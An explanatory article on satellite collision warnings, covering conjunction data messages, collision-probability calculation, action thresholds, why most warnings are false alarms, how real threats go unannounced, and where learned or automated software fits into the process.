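# AI-assisted collision warning for satellites: false alarms, missed threats and reliance on automated tools

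## How is a satellite warned that it may be hit?

Conjunction assessment predicts close approaches, or conjunctions, between objects in orbit and estimates how dangerous each one is. A conjunction involves a primary object, the satellite an operator wants to protect, and a secondary object, which may be another satellite, a spent rocket stage or a piece of debris. If the estimated danger is high enough, the operator fires the primary's thrusters hours or days ahead so that the two objects pass at a safer distance.

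*Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) reports that most operators made collision-avoidance manoeuvres routine after a series of accidents and explosions. These included the destruction of the Chinese satellite Fengyun-1C in 2007 and the collision of the satellites Iridium-33 and Cosmos-2251 in 2009. The paper estimates that low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 km, contains more than 900,000 debris objects at least a centimetre in radius. Shielding may protect a satellite against the smaller ones, but an impact with anything more than 10 cm across would most likely destroy it.

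Most warnings come from conventional software, which uses equations written by people to calculate how objects move under gravity and drag, how far apart two of them will pass, and how likely they are to collide. Space agencies have also tried learned models, which are fitted to past data. Some satellite operators let software order an avoidance manoeuvre without human approval, which either kind of software could be set up to do.

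### Tracking, orbit estimation and screening

A warning begins with tracking. The US Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of sensors on the ground and in space, tracks objects as small as about 10 cm. Defense Daily reported that the 18th Space Defense Squadron, a unit of the US Space Force, collects hundreds of thousands of the network's observations a day. The squadron also maintains a catalogue of every object it can track.

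Sensors observe each object only occasionally, so software fits an orbit to scattered observations. The fit produces a best estimate of the object's position and velocity at a given moment, and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain that estimate is and in which directions. The uncertainty in position can be pictured as an ellipsoid around the estimated point. In low orbit, the ellipsoid is usually longest along the direction of travel, because an error in the assumed air drag makes the object arrive earlier or later than predicted.

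The software then runs the orbit forward in time, and the ellipsoid grows. Drag is the main reason nobody issues low-orbit warnings more than about seven days ahead, as Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith explain in *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence*. CARA is the NASA team that assesses conjunctions for the agency's uncrewed missions.

Tracking cannot reveal a manoeuvre that an operator has planned but not yet made. To account for planned manoeuvres, the squadron needs the operator's own ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions over time that includes planned burns. According to NASA, the squadron works from tracking data, operator ephemerides or both. Many operators supply no ephemeris. According to a Russian press report, *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026), SpaceX says that its Starlink satellites had conjunctions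 in 2026 with about 650 manoeuvring satellites of other companies and agencies, and that only about half of these shared orbital data.

The next step is screening, the search for pairs of trajectories that come close. An old count from Defense Daily listed 44,800 catalogued objects, which makes about a billion possible pairs. Screening software therefore draws a box around each primary object and reports only the objects that enter it.

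The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) gives the box sizes used by TraCSS, the US civil warning system. For a satellite between 500 and 750 km up, the box measures 0.4 km vertically and 25 km both along and across the track. Below 500 km, where the air is thicker, the horizontal dimensions grow to 44 km along the track and 51 km across it. The shallow shape suits the errors in predicted positions, because drag leaves an object's height fairly well known but its timing much less so. If an object crossing from the side is late, the error appears as distance across the satellite's track. An object that enters the box may still pass many kilometres away, so a screening hit calls for further calculation before any alarm.

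### The message and its updates

Each prediction of a close approach produces a conjunction data message (CDM), a standard text file that identifies the two objects and the type of the secondary object. It gives the time of closest approach (TCA), the predicted distance between the objects at that time (the miss distance), and the positions, velocities and covariances of both objects. The data set that the European Space Agency (ESA) made from its own CDMs has 103 attributes per message.

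The first CDM for a low-orbit conjunction can arrive about a week before TCA. TraCSS screens five days ahead when it has only catalogue data and seven when the operator has supplied an ephemeris. Updates follow as sensors track the objects again, and the uncertainty normally shrinks because the forecast covers less time. About three messages a day has been the norm for years, which matches the military's practice of sending one round every eight hours, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Commerce initiates civil space tracking operations with beta users* (2024). TraCSS screens six times a day.

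Three messages a day for a week would make 21, but operators seldom get that many. ESA's records for 2015 to 2019 show an average of 13 per conjunction, with a range from 1 to 23. Mashiku and colleagues report lower numbers at NASA, where most high-risk conjunctions come with fewer than seven messages, and those with a predicted miss of under 5 km with fewer than four. More frequent screening does not by itself solve this, because a new message relies on old observations if no sensor has seen the debris since the last run.

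### From a miss distance to a probability

A predicted miss of 300 m is safe if both objects' positions are accurate to 10 m, but may not be if they are accurate only to 200 m. Operators therefore use the probability of collision (Pc), the computed chance that the true separation will be smaller than the hard-body radius. The hard-body radius is the sum of the two objects' radii, treating both as spheres.

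The most accurate way to get Pc is to simulate the encounter many thousands of times, drawing positions and velocities at random from within the uncertainty each time, and count the hits. This Monte Carlo method takes too long for routine screening of a whole catalogue, so analysts normally reduce the problem to two dimensions. Objects in low orbit often meet at around 10 km per second, and at that speed the secondary crosses a few hundred metres of uncertainty in a few hundredths of a second. In that time its path relative to the primary is practically a straight line. Whether it hits depends only on where that line cuts the conjunction plane, the plane at right angles to the relative velocity.

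If the two objects' position errors are independent, the software adds their covariances and projects the sum onto the conjunction plane, where it forms an ellipse. In the same plane, the software draws a circle with the hard-body radius, centred one miss distance from the centre of the ellipse. The probability of collision (Pc) is the share of the probability that falls inside the circle.

For a simple case the answer fits on one line. Let the uncertainty be circular, with a standard deviation S in every direction in the plane, and let the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. At a distance D from the centre, the probability per square metre is exp(−D²/2S²) / (2πS²). If S is much larger than the hard-body radius R, this density hardly changes across the circle, so one can multiply it by the circle's area, πR²:

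Pc ≈ (R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²)

For a satellite and a fragment with R = 5 m, S = 200 m and D = 300 m, the first factor is 25/80,000, or 0.00031. The exponent is −90,000/80,000 = −1.125, which makes the second factor 0.325. Their product is 0.000101, or about 1 in 10,000.

Pc is sensitive to its inputs. If the predicted miss in the example were 600 m, Pc would be about 1 in 290,000. A larger S can raise or lower Pc, depending on D. Pc is also proportional to the square of the combined radius, which is often a guess. When TraCSS has no size data from the operator, it assumes 5 m for a satellite, 3 m for a rocket body and 1 m for debris. The Office of Space Commerce warns that these defaults may overstate the risk for small objects. The overstatement can be large. If the true combined radius in the example were 1 m and the other inputs were unchanged, Pc would be 25 times smaller, about 1 in 250,000.

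The shortcut also has limits, because it requires normally distributed errors and a fast encounter. When two objects drift past each other slowly, as satellites in similar orbits may do, their relative motion can't be treated as a straight line, so the two-dimensional Pc is no longer valid.

### Thresholds, the decision and the manoeuvre

An operator compares Pc with an action threshold, the value above which it prepares or makes an avoidance manoeuvre. Many operators in low orbit use 1 in 10,000, a figure that Uriot and colleagues describe as having become a default over time. ESA sets its thresholds mission by mission, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and begins to watch a conjunction at a level typically ten times lower than that. (SpaceX goes much lower for Starlink, to 3 in 10 million.)

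Thresholds differ because the right one depends on the satellite, on the size of the objects it is likely to meet, and above all on how much of its collision risk the operator wants to remove. Lowering the threshold removes more risk but requires more manoeuvres. Of 15,321 conjunctions in ESA's data, 30 had a final Pc of at least 1 in 10,000, 131 had at least 1 in 100,000, and 515 had at least 1 in a million, so each tenfold reduction in the threshold roughly quadrupled the number of cases. The true number of high-risk cases was larger, since ESA left out events in which the satellite had already had to move. A low threshold suits a mission with plenty of fuel and an expensive instrument better than one that loses a day of observations with each burn.

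In the running example, Pc is just above the common threshold of 1 in 10,000. Suppose that a day later new tracking halves the uncertainty to 100 m and leaves the predicted miss at 300 m. Pc falls to about 1 in 72,000. An operator using the common threshold can now leave the satellite on its current path, but an ESA mission with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 still has reason to move.

Operators have little time to decide whether to move a satellite. At ESA, when the risk nears or passes the threshold, the Space Debris Office alerts the control team a few days before closest approach and meets with flight dynamics and mission operations specialists. ESA plans potential manoeuvres at least two days ahead. NASA usually makes the critical decisions between a couple of days and several hours before closest approach. Waiting gives operators better data but less time to plan, and a later burn generally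 has to be larger to create the same separation.

Before the burn, the operator has to make sure that the new path does not lead into another object. On TraCSS it can upload a candidate trajectory and have it screened against the whole catalogue, generally within minutes, though a routine run in progress can delay the result by up to 45 minutes. It should then upload the chosen trajectory as its operational ephemeris, so that everyone else's warnings take the manoeuvre into account. Even a well-planned burn has drawbacks. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, lists propellant use, interrupted payload work, a changed set of future conjunctions and a possible surprise for another operator.

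### Who sends the warnings

The US military is still the main source of warnings. In a mission directive, Space Operations Command (2023), then the Space Force's operational command, organised two active-duty units, the 18th and 19th Space Defense Squadrons, around cataloguing satellites and avoiding collisions. Operators worldwide receive the military's messages through the website space-track.org.

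The United States has planned since 2018 to move this service to a civil agency. The Office of Space Commerce, part of the Department of Commerce, is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which currently runs alongside the military service. According to the office's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*, the military will eventually stop sending routine safety warnings but will keep maintaining the authoritative catalogue. TraCSS runs the same family of military orbit software, and the office describes its results as operationally equivalent to the military's, so it will not provide an independent second opinion.

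TraCSS has grown quickly but is still in its trial phase. The Office of Space Commerce had 17 pilot organisations in February 2026. By November, according to its *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), it had 90, with more than 15,580 satellites between them, and 13 national governments had read-only accounts. *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reported in late August that budget uncertainty was keeping the system in its pilot phase, and in November the office still called its users pilot organisations. The administration requested $11 million for the whole office in fiscal 2027, down from $52.5 million enacted for 2026, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House subcommittee that work on TraCSS would continue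 under that budget, and that the office was considering user fees and a contractor-owned system, among other models. The office provides the service "as is", with no warranty that the data are free of error.

Europe has its own service, EU SST (European Union Space Surveillance and Tracking). EU SST and the Office of Space Commerce are working together on common standards, including for when a conjunction warrants a notification.

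The other providers are companies. Satcat offers screening, conjunction assessment and manoeuvre planning. LeoLabs tracks objects with its own radars. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 the company signed a conditional $150 million loan from the Pentagon to help pay for more radars. SpaceX runs a free platform open to all operators. It screens each uploaded trajectory against the others and against SpaceX's own catalogue, Stargaze. SpaceX says the platform sends out CDMs within a minute.

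Stargaze uses sensors aboard satellites and detects objects of about half a metre or larger, so it misses a lot of smaller debris that is still dangerous. The US military has since given SpaceX access to part of its high-accuracy catalogue, according to UA.News' *US military granted SpaceX access to sensitive data*, which cites the Guardian. An operator who subscribes to several services may therefore get several messages about the same close approach, with different collision probabilities, and some of those messages may rely on the same radars.

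### Where software enters

Software can do work at five points between the catalogue and the burn.

| Step | What the software does | Conventional or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Finds pairs of trajectories that come close and writes the CDM | Conventional |
| Forecasting | Estimates from the messages so far what Pc will be near TCA | People or simple rules; agencies have tried learned models |
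| Sorting | Puts the conjunctions that need attention first | Usually a threshold on Pc; agencies have tried learned models |
| Recommending | Proposes a manoeuvre and checks it against the catalogue | Conventional trajectory calculation; a learned model could rank the options |
| Ordering | Commands the manoeuvre with no person approving it | Either kind, if the operator has given it the authority |

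Learned models have been applied mostly in the second and third steps. ESA released its data set in October 2019 for a public competition in which 96 teams tried to forecast the final risk of a conjunction from messages issued at least two days before TCA. NASA's CARA team used more than 450,000 messages from 2015 to 2018 to test whether neural networks and other methods could separate safe conjunctions from unsafe ones early. In both cases the learned models take in the positions, covariances and Pc values produced by conventional physics-based software, along with any errors in them.

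The last row of the table concerns authority, which is separate from learning. A program that reads a CDM, calculates Pc, compares it with a fixed number and fires the thrusters may have no learned part, while a neural network may only reorder an analyst's list. Oktenli makes a similar distinction between estimating and acting. Pc is an estimate that depends on a model, and he argues that designers who let an automated pipeline act on it directly have "converted a measurement into a mandate". He wants operators to settle beforehand which manoeuvres the software may start and under what conditions, but not to approve every small correction, since that could itself be dangerous in a large fleet. The phrase "AI collision avoidance" can cover any of these arrangements, so the name alone doesn't establish which step a product performs, whether it learned to do so from data, or whether it can fire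 a thruster.

### Two kinds of false alarm, and the missed threat

"False alarm" can mean two things in this field. One is a warning that is withdrawn because the risk falls below the threshold when better tracking data arrive. Mashiku and colleagues describe a "Satellite A" that was predicted to have a high-risk close approach on the fifth day of a monitoring period. Around the fourth day, an updated orbit estimate removed the threat. The first estimate was reasonable given the data available at the time, but the people on duty had spent some days attending to it.

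An unneeded manoeuvre is one made to avoid a collision that would not have happened. It uses fuel and working time, and it is hard to identify afterwards because nobody can observe the pass that would have taken place if the satellite had not moved. Analysts can only calculate where the satellite would have been and compare that with later tracking of the other object.

A missed threat is a real danger for which no warning came, or for which the warning came too late or with too low a rating to prompt action. For example, solar storms change the drag on everything in low orbit at once, and conjunctions are then sometimes detected less than eight hours before closest approach. An operator that needs two days to plan a burn can do very little in that time. Uriot and colleagues consider a missed threat far more disastrous than a false alarm. Missed threats are also rarer in the records than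 false alarms, which makes them harder to measure and gives a learned model fewer examples to learn from.

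## Why are most collision warnings false alarms?

Most collision warnings are false alarms, even when every sensor and program works as it should, because collisions between tracked objects are very rare and a good forecast still leaves the objects' positions uncertain by far more than the size of a satellite.

### The odds at 1 in 10,000

If Pc is well calibrated, then of all the conjunctions with a Pc of 1 in 10,000, one in 10,000 would end in a collision. An operator who moves the satellite each time makes, on average, 9,999 unneeded manoeuvres for every collision prevented.

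Moving a satellite can still be rational, because a manoeuvre costs far less than a satellite. If a collision would destroy a $300 million satellite, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $30,000. An operator that can remove nearly all of that risk for less than $30,000 in fuel, staff time and lost service should do so. The true loss is larger, because a collision also scatters debris that threatens other operators' satellites. Operators accept even more unneeded manoeuvres when lives are at stake. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) gives 1 in 100,000 as the usual threshold for crewed missions.

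A Pc of 1 in 10,000 is high for a conjunction. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that an object entering the screening volume will hit the satellite at roughly one in a million, before considering anything else about the pass. This figure is the area of the hard-body circle divided by the area of the screening volume's cross-section in the conjunction plane. A conjunction at 1 in 10,000 is about a hundred times as likely to end in a collision as the average object entering the volume, but it will still almost certainly end harmlessly. Dozens of conjunctions occur in low orbit every day, yet the paper counts only one case, the 2009 collision of Iridium-33 and Cosmos-2251, in which operators should have moved a satellite but didn't.

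Collisions are too rare for anyone to say with confidence whether real Pc values are well calibrated. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 76,225 real conjunctions supplied by NASA, using the message closest to 12 hours before TCA for each. The average Pc was about 1.8 in 100,000, which implies 1.4 expected collisions, but the data contain none. Well-calibrated Pc values would produce that result about a quarter of the time, and values that were too high would produce it more often. Operators may also have moved some of the satellites to avoid collisions.

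### Why early warnings fall away

At closest approach the objects either hit or miss, so the probability of collision (Pc) in effect ends at one or zero. If Pc is well calibrated, its later values must average out to its present value. Of every 10,000 conjunctions with a Pc of 1 in 10,000 today, an average of 9,999 must therefore end in a miss. By the same reasoning, no more than 1 in 100 of these conjunctions, on average, can ever reach a Pc of 1 in 100.

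The probability of collision (Pc) often falls steeply. In ESA's records, 9,505 of the 15,321 conjunctions had a final Pc of no more than 1 in 10³⁰, which is effectively zero. Uriot and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking uncertainty, which in most cases makes it clear that the objects will keep a safe distance.

Pc may rise before it falls, however. Take the earlier example of a satellite and a fragment with a combined radius of 5 m, and suppose that the predicted miss stays at 300 m while tracking improves:

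| Uncertainty in each direction (S) | Pc |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | about 1 in 84,000 |
| 200 m | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 m | about 1 in 72,000 |
| 50 m | about 1 in 13 billion |

At first, the objects' positions are so uncertain that the probability is spread thinly and little of it falls on the satellite, so the collision probability (Pc) is low. Better tracking reduces the uncertainty, and Pc rises for a while as more of the probability falls on the satellite. Once the uncertainty is small compared with the miss distance, Pc falls sharply. An operator would see a modest risk, then a warning, then a negligible risk, although the predicted miss distance never changed.

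Carpenter and colleagues describe the same rise and fall in collision probability, but also an exception. When the satellite TIMED, which cannot manoeuvre, approached the defunct Cosmos 2221, the probability kept rising to high levels until closest approach, but the two missed each other.

Some false alarms come from old tracking data. If sensors last saw a fragment two days ago and the close approach is five days off, the software has to project its orbit across seven days. If the assumed drag is wrong by a constant amount, the error along the track grows with the square of the time, so a six-day projection is about four times as far off as a three-day one. An object in low orbit covers roughly 7.5 km a second, so arriving a tenth of a second late puts it 750 m from its predicted position. A single new observation can therefore change the predicted miss distance enough to end the warning.

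Overstated covariance also causes false alarms. Providers sometimes add an allowance for errors in the orbit model, and the allowance can be too large. Suppose the true uncertainty in the example was 100 m, but the message gave 200 m. The operator would see a Pc of 1 in 10,000 when the right figure was 1 in 72,000, and might start planning a burn for that reason alone.

The assumed size of the objects also affects the number of warnings. When Elkantassi and colleagues replaced a standard hard-body radius of 20 m with radii chosen for each mission, the number of the NASA conjunctions with a Pc above 1 in 10,000 fell from 503 to 318. More than a third of the warnings at that threshold thus came from the default radius.

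### Good detectors and rare dangers

Operators want to know early which few conjunctions will stay dangerous. Suppose 20 of 10,000 conjunctions will still be above the action threshold at the last update, which is close to the rate ESA recorded (30 in 15,321). Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of the dangerous conjunctions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
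|---|---|---|---|
| Stay dangerous | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Become safe | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 518 flags are correct, so the detector's precision is about 4%. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of safe conjunctions, but there are 499 safe conjunctions for every dangerous one. If 2,000 of the 10,000 conjunctions were dangerous, the same detector's precision would be 83%.

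Even a detector that caught all 20 dangerous conjunctions would have a precision of under 4% if it still wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones. Cutting that 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to about 28%, and cutting it to about 0.2% would make half the flags correct. Even a correct flag would mean only that Pc stayed above the threshold, and nearly all of the 20 dangerous conjunctions would pass without a collision.

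### Warnings received and manoeuvres made

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) analysed more than 150,000 US military alerts for its Earth-orbiting satellites in 2025 and made 18 avoidance manoeuvres, 14 in low orbit and four in geosynchronous orbit, according to its *Indian Space Situational Awareness Report (ISSAR) for 2025 Released* (2026). The Indian government had 22 working satellites in low orbit and 31 in geosynchronous orbit at the end of that year.

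That is more than 8,000 alerts per manoeuvre, but ISRO does not specify whether an alert is a single message or a distinct conjunction. If each alert is a message, and each conjunction generates 13 messages, the average in ESA's data, then the 150,000 alerts would come from about 11,500 conjunctions, or some 640 per manoeuvre. ISRO also avoided some close approaches by adjusting burns it had already planned, and it does not count these adjustments among the 18 manoeuvres.

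The number of alerts has grown much faster than the number of manoeuvres. ISRO received about 13,000 alerts from the US military in 2022, according to its *Indian Space Situational Assessment 2022*. The Week's *ISRO carried out 122 Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in 14 years* (2025) gives more than 53,000 for 2024, when ISRO made ten avoidance manoeuvres. ISRO sees the latest figures as a sign of congestion, though a change in what the military reports could also have raised them. The US military's total output also grew, to about 600,000 conjunction data messages (CDMs) a day in 2023, three times the 2020 rate, according to *Collision avoidance* by DLR, the German space agency.

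Few alerts need detailed analysis, and fewer lead to a manoeuvre. According to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019), a typical satellite in low orbit drew hundreds of alerts a week. Each of ESA's own satellites had about two alerts a week that needed hours of detailed analysis, and made more than one avoidance manoeuvre a year on average. Analysts therefore examined up to a hundred cases for every manoeuvre. The European service EU SST reported detecting more than 7,000 close approaches in the first half of 2021, and classed nearly 190 as high-interest events, which call for closer analysis and extra tracking.

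### What a manoeuvre costs

To move a satellite out of the way of debris, staff have to analyse the debris's path, calculate the risk, design the manoeuvre, send the commands and check the result, as ESA's *Collision Warning* (2019) explains. ESA did this 28 times in 2018. Each manoeuvre burns fuel that would have extended the mission, and operators often have to switch off instruments during it, according to ESA's *Dodging debris to keep satellites safe* (2021).

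A burn along the satellite's path slightly changes how long each orbit takes, and the difference accumulates, so a later burn has to be larger. Changing the speed by 1 cm per second shifts the satellite by about 2.6 km within a day. With half a day left, the same shift requires a change of 2 cm per second. Returning to the original orbit takes additional fuel.

A manoeuvre can also create new conjunctions. During 2025 ISRO revised 82 manoeuvre plans for its low-orbit satellites because the new path would have led to another close approach. It made 563 manoeuvres in low orbit that year, including routine ones, or roughly seven for every revision. Screening caught these problems, but an operator may still steer into the path of an object whose orbit is poorly known, or miscalculate the burn.

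The total cost to most operators has so far been modest. SpaceNews reported in 2023 that NASA had estimated that debris cost US operators only $58 million a year. Bhavya Lal, a senior NASA official, said that most operators incurred little cost from conjunction assessments or avoidance manoeuvres. That estimate predates much of the recent growth in alerts, and some operators bear more of the cost than others. Carpenter and colleagues point out that hundreds of false alarms a year are not trivial, even if a single one may be.

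### Moving the threshold

Lowering the action threshold removes more risk, but with diminishing returns. In the NASA data, 318 conjunctions had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000, and 7,045 had one above 1 in 10 million. An operator using the lower threshold would have to handle 22 times as many cases, most of them far less dangerous than the first 318.

According to ESA's records, lowering the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would have added 101 conjunctions between 2015 and 2019. Each had a Pc below 1 in 10,000, so manoeuvring to avoid all 101 would have prevented, on average, at most about 0.01 collisions. For the $300 million satellite, each manoeuvre would avoid an expected loss of roughly $3,000 to $30,000. Whether that justifies a burn depends on the mission's own costs.

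Operators also have to choose when to decide whether to manoeuvre. In *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose when a satellite should move and compared it with a rule of moving 24 hours before closest approach. Moving early could save fuel, but the satellite would sometimes move for conjunctions that later data would have cleared. On historical conjunctions, the model used less propellant per manoeuvre than the 24-hour rule but more in total, so it must have made more manoeuvres. On synthetic conjunctions, it used less by both measures. The historical result deserves more weight because the synthetic conjunctions follow the researchers' own assumptions about how risk changes over time.

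### Operators who stay put

Some operators do not move their satellites when they receive a collision warning. Moriba Jah, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and chief scientist at the company Privateer, argues in Aerospace America that false positives are the root cause. Operators have ignored alarms without suffering a collision, but Jah expects one eventually, and he fears that constant false alarms make operators less responsive to real ones.

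Jah names no operators and gives no counts, so the size of the problem is unclear. But arithmetic supports his point about luck. He says alerts go out when the probability of collision reaches 1 in 1,000. An operator that ignored 50 conjunctions at that level would still have a 95% chance of no collision, and would probably conclude that ignoring them was safe. If a hundred operators did the same, about five would have a collision. An operator's lack of collisions is therefore poor evidence that it can safely ignore warnings.

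An operator has responded correctly to a warning if it waits for another update, sees the collision probability fall below its threshold, and does not maneuver. This may look the same to an outsider as ignoring the warning.

### Remedies and their risks

Better tracking would reduce the uncertainty itself. Elkantassi and colleagues divided every covariance in the NASA data by 100, equivalent to making positions ten times as accurate. The number of conjunctions at or above 1 in 10,000 fell by more than a third, to 197. This is only a rough guide because they left the predicted miss distances unchanged, and real tracking would change those too. More sensitive sensors would also add conjunctions by finding small debris missing from today's catalogues.

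Buying data from more providers can add to the confusion caused by conflicting messages. Joe Chan, chairman of the Space Data Association, a nonprofit through which operators share orbital data, says in Space4Peace's *Managing space domain awareness data has become a greater challenge* that operators already have almost too much information and do not know what to do with it. Vendors' claims are also hard to compare. SpaceNews' *Who has the best map of orbit?* reports that Ecosmic, an Italian start-up, analysed more than 1,000 alerts and attributed 268 false alerts and one overlooked conjunction to the US military's Space-Track service, but no false alerts to its own platform. Nobody independent has confirmed these figures. Ecosmic must also be using a narrow definition of "false", because practically every alert from either service would count as false if the word meant only that no collision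 followed.

Sharing ephemerides removes another source of error by telling trackers about planned manoeuvres. EU SST expects operators that can calculate their own orbits to upload ephemerides regularly, including planned manoeuvres. Shared data can greatly improve accuracy. Payload reported that in a 2022 trial on geostationary satellites, the software company COMSPOC rated its own accuracy at seven times the current standard, thanks to data from the Space Data Association. The result may not apply in low orbit, where drag is a major source of error.

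A shared plan can also mislead if an operator cancels a burn and does not update the file, because others will screen against a path that the satellite never takes. Chan told SpaceNews that operators' systems use different coordinate conventions, and that small discrepancies between them can cause large problems in calculating close approaches. No one can supply an ephemeris with planned burns for a dead satellite or a fragment, and debris accounted for the vast majority of ESA's avoidance manoeuvres in 2019.

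Filtering reduces the number of warnings, but any filter may discard a real threat. The detector in the base-rate example missed one in 20 dangerous conjunctions. Elkantassi and colleagues found the same problem with a more cautious test, which flags a conjunction unless the data rule out a hit. Its strict setting flagged 11,576 of the NASA conjunctions, including every one with a Pc of at least 1 in 10,000. A looser setting removed more than half of the flags, including those on 79 conjunctions at or above that Pc, a quarter of all such conjunctions. None of the 79 is known to have been a real threat, since the data contain no collisions, but an operator choosing a setting in advance could not have known that there would be none.

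Operators can also wait to decide whether to manoeuvre until more warnings have been ruled out. ESA's project CREAM (Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation) is meant to automate enough of the work to allow this. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a ground-based prototype that issues alerts and designs manoeuvres, and plans for wider pilot use and demonstrations in orbit. However, a late decision requires a larger burn and leaves less time to recover if a command fails to reach the satellite.

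ISRO reduces the number of false alarms by checking US alerts against its own, more accurate orbit data. Where it can, it also shifts a routine burn so that the satellite avoids the other object. If the alarm proves false, ISRO has lost little, because the satellite needed the burn anyway. ISRO's *Indian Space Situational Assessment Report (ISSAR) for 2024 Released* credits these shifted burns, along with better ephemerides and a larger screening volume, for a fall in avoidance manoeuvres that year. The method requires a routine burn due at about the right time, which is more likely for a satellite that often has to correct its orbit.

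## How can a real threat go unannounced?

A dangerous pass can go unannounced because sensors never detected the other object or because screening software discarded the pair. A forecast may also have rated the risk too low for anyone to act on it. One of the satellites may have changed course without notice, or the upper atmosphere may have changed after the last forecast. Better software can help with some of these failures, but most of them result from missing measurements or unshared plans.

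### Objects too small to track

Operators receive warnings only about catalogued objects, and much of the dangerous debris is too small to be in the catalogue. According to the estimate in the first section, low orbit contains about 20 times as many pieces with a radius of at least a centimetre as there are objects in the whole catalogue.

According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026), millimetre-sized debris is the most likely to end a mission in low orbit by penetrating the spacecraft. This conclusion comes from risk assessments for many NASA missions and from a panel study by the agency's Engineering and Safety Center. Such small pieces are dangerous because they move so fast. An aluminium sphere 3 mm across weighs about 0.04 g, but at 10 km per second it has roughly 1,900 joules of energy, comparable to a rifle bullet.

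NASA's ranking is based on calculated risk rather than a count of strikes, which are hard to document. Engineers have no recorded orbit for an untracked particle, so they can't match its path to the time of the damage. From the ground, an impact may also look much like an electrical or mechanical failure.

Better software cannot warn of a collision with debris too small to track, because the calculation needs an orbit for both objects. A model trained on conjunction data messages (CDMs) has the same limit, since this debris never appears in them. NASA does measure small debris with the HUSIR and Goldstone radars, which helps engineers estimate how much of it a satellite will meet and how much shielding to fit. More sensitive tracking could add some of the larger pieces to the catalogue.

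### Satellites too new for the catalogue

A full-sized satellite can also be missing from the catalogue just after launch. Launch screening checks that a rocket and its payloads will not hit anything. In a status report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) describes a gap between the end of this screening and when the military catalogues the new satellites and begins to screen them. The gap lasts from one day to several weeks, depending on how many satellites the rocket releases and how closely together, because it takes time to identify each object in a cluster from sensor data.

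SpaceX releases its own satellites at an average height of around 300 km, where few others operate. It also arranges temporary catalogue numbers before launch so that it can upload predicted trajectories soon after the satellites separate from the rocket. According to the company, many other operators are slower than they could be to arrange these numbers and upload trajectories, and some release satellites directly at heights where other fleets already operate.

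A close pass in December 2025 is an example of this gap. On 9 December, US time, the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine satellites from Jiuquan on a Kinetica 1 rocket. Thubron reports in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become* that one of them passed STARLINK-6079 560 km above the eastern Pacific on 12 December, at about 1:42 a.m. US Eastern time. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, said the satellites passed within 200 m of each other and that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit.

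CAS Space replied that it always uses a ground-based tracking system to choose launch windows that avoid known satellites and debris, and that this step is mandatory. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites* quotes a second statement, in which the company said that the incident, if confirmed, happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, long after the launch mission had ended. CAS Space offered to coordinate with satellite operators, and Nicolls welcomed the response.

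The two accounts are compatible, because CAS Space was describing what it did before launch and Nicolls was complaining about a lack of action afterwards. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellites, called the company's explanation reasonable, because launch screening does not usually extend to two days after launch. Republic World's *Starlink Satellite Faces 200‑Meter Close Call With Chinese Rocket Payload, Says SpaceX* (2025) reports that McDowell found the close approach in US Space Force data, under catalogue number 67001, but could not tell which of the nine satellites was involved. The 200 m figure comes from SpaceX, and it is unclear whether the military had published a usable orbit for the object before the pass.

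Better screening software would have made little difference because there was no orbital data to screen. The satellite's owner could have supplied it by uploading an ephemeris after separation, or the military could have catalogued the object sooner.

### Pairs that the software discards

Catalogued objects can be overlooked too. Comparing every pair in detail takes too much computing, so screening software usually begins with quick filters. One compares the range of heights that each orbit covers. If one object stays between 500 and 520 km and another between 700 and 720 km, the software drops the pair. Further filters check whether the two paths pass close to each other anywhere, and whether both objects reach that place at about the same time.

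Because orbits are uncertain, the height filter needs a margin. Some software applies the same margin, such as 50 km, to every object. In *Scalable LEO Conjunction Screening using Adaptive Synthetic-Covariance Thresholds*, Srinivas, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed margin is needlessly wide for objects with well-known orbits and may be too narrow for the rest, in which case the software could drop a pair that will meet.

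Their adaptive filter sets a separate margin for each object. It takes up to eight earlier public orbits, calculates where each would put the object now, and measures how far those positions differ from the latest orbit. It then projects the difference up to seven days ahead and sets the margin at two standard deviations of the resulting error in height. Of the 570.9 million possible pairs among 33,791 objects, the fixed margin left 228.6 million for closer study and the adaptive margin left 162.8 million. The adaptive filter kept every close approach in two reference sets.

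Better software clearly helps at this step, but the test shows only that the quick filter agrees with a fuller calculation. The reference sets came from calculated trajectories, which could themselves be wrong about where the objects were. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that errors common to all of an object's public orbits can cancel out when the program compares them. A consistently wrong orbit could therefore look well known and receive a narrow margin.

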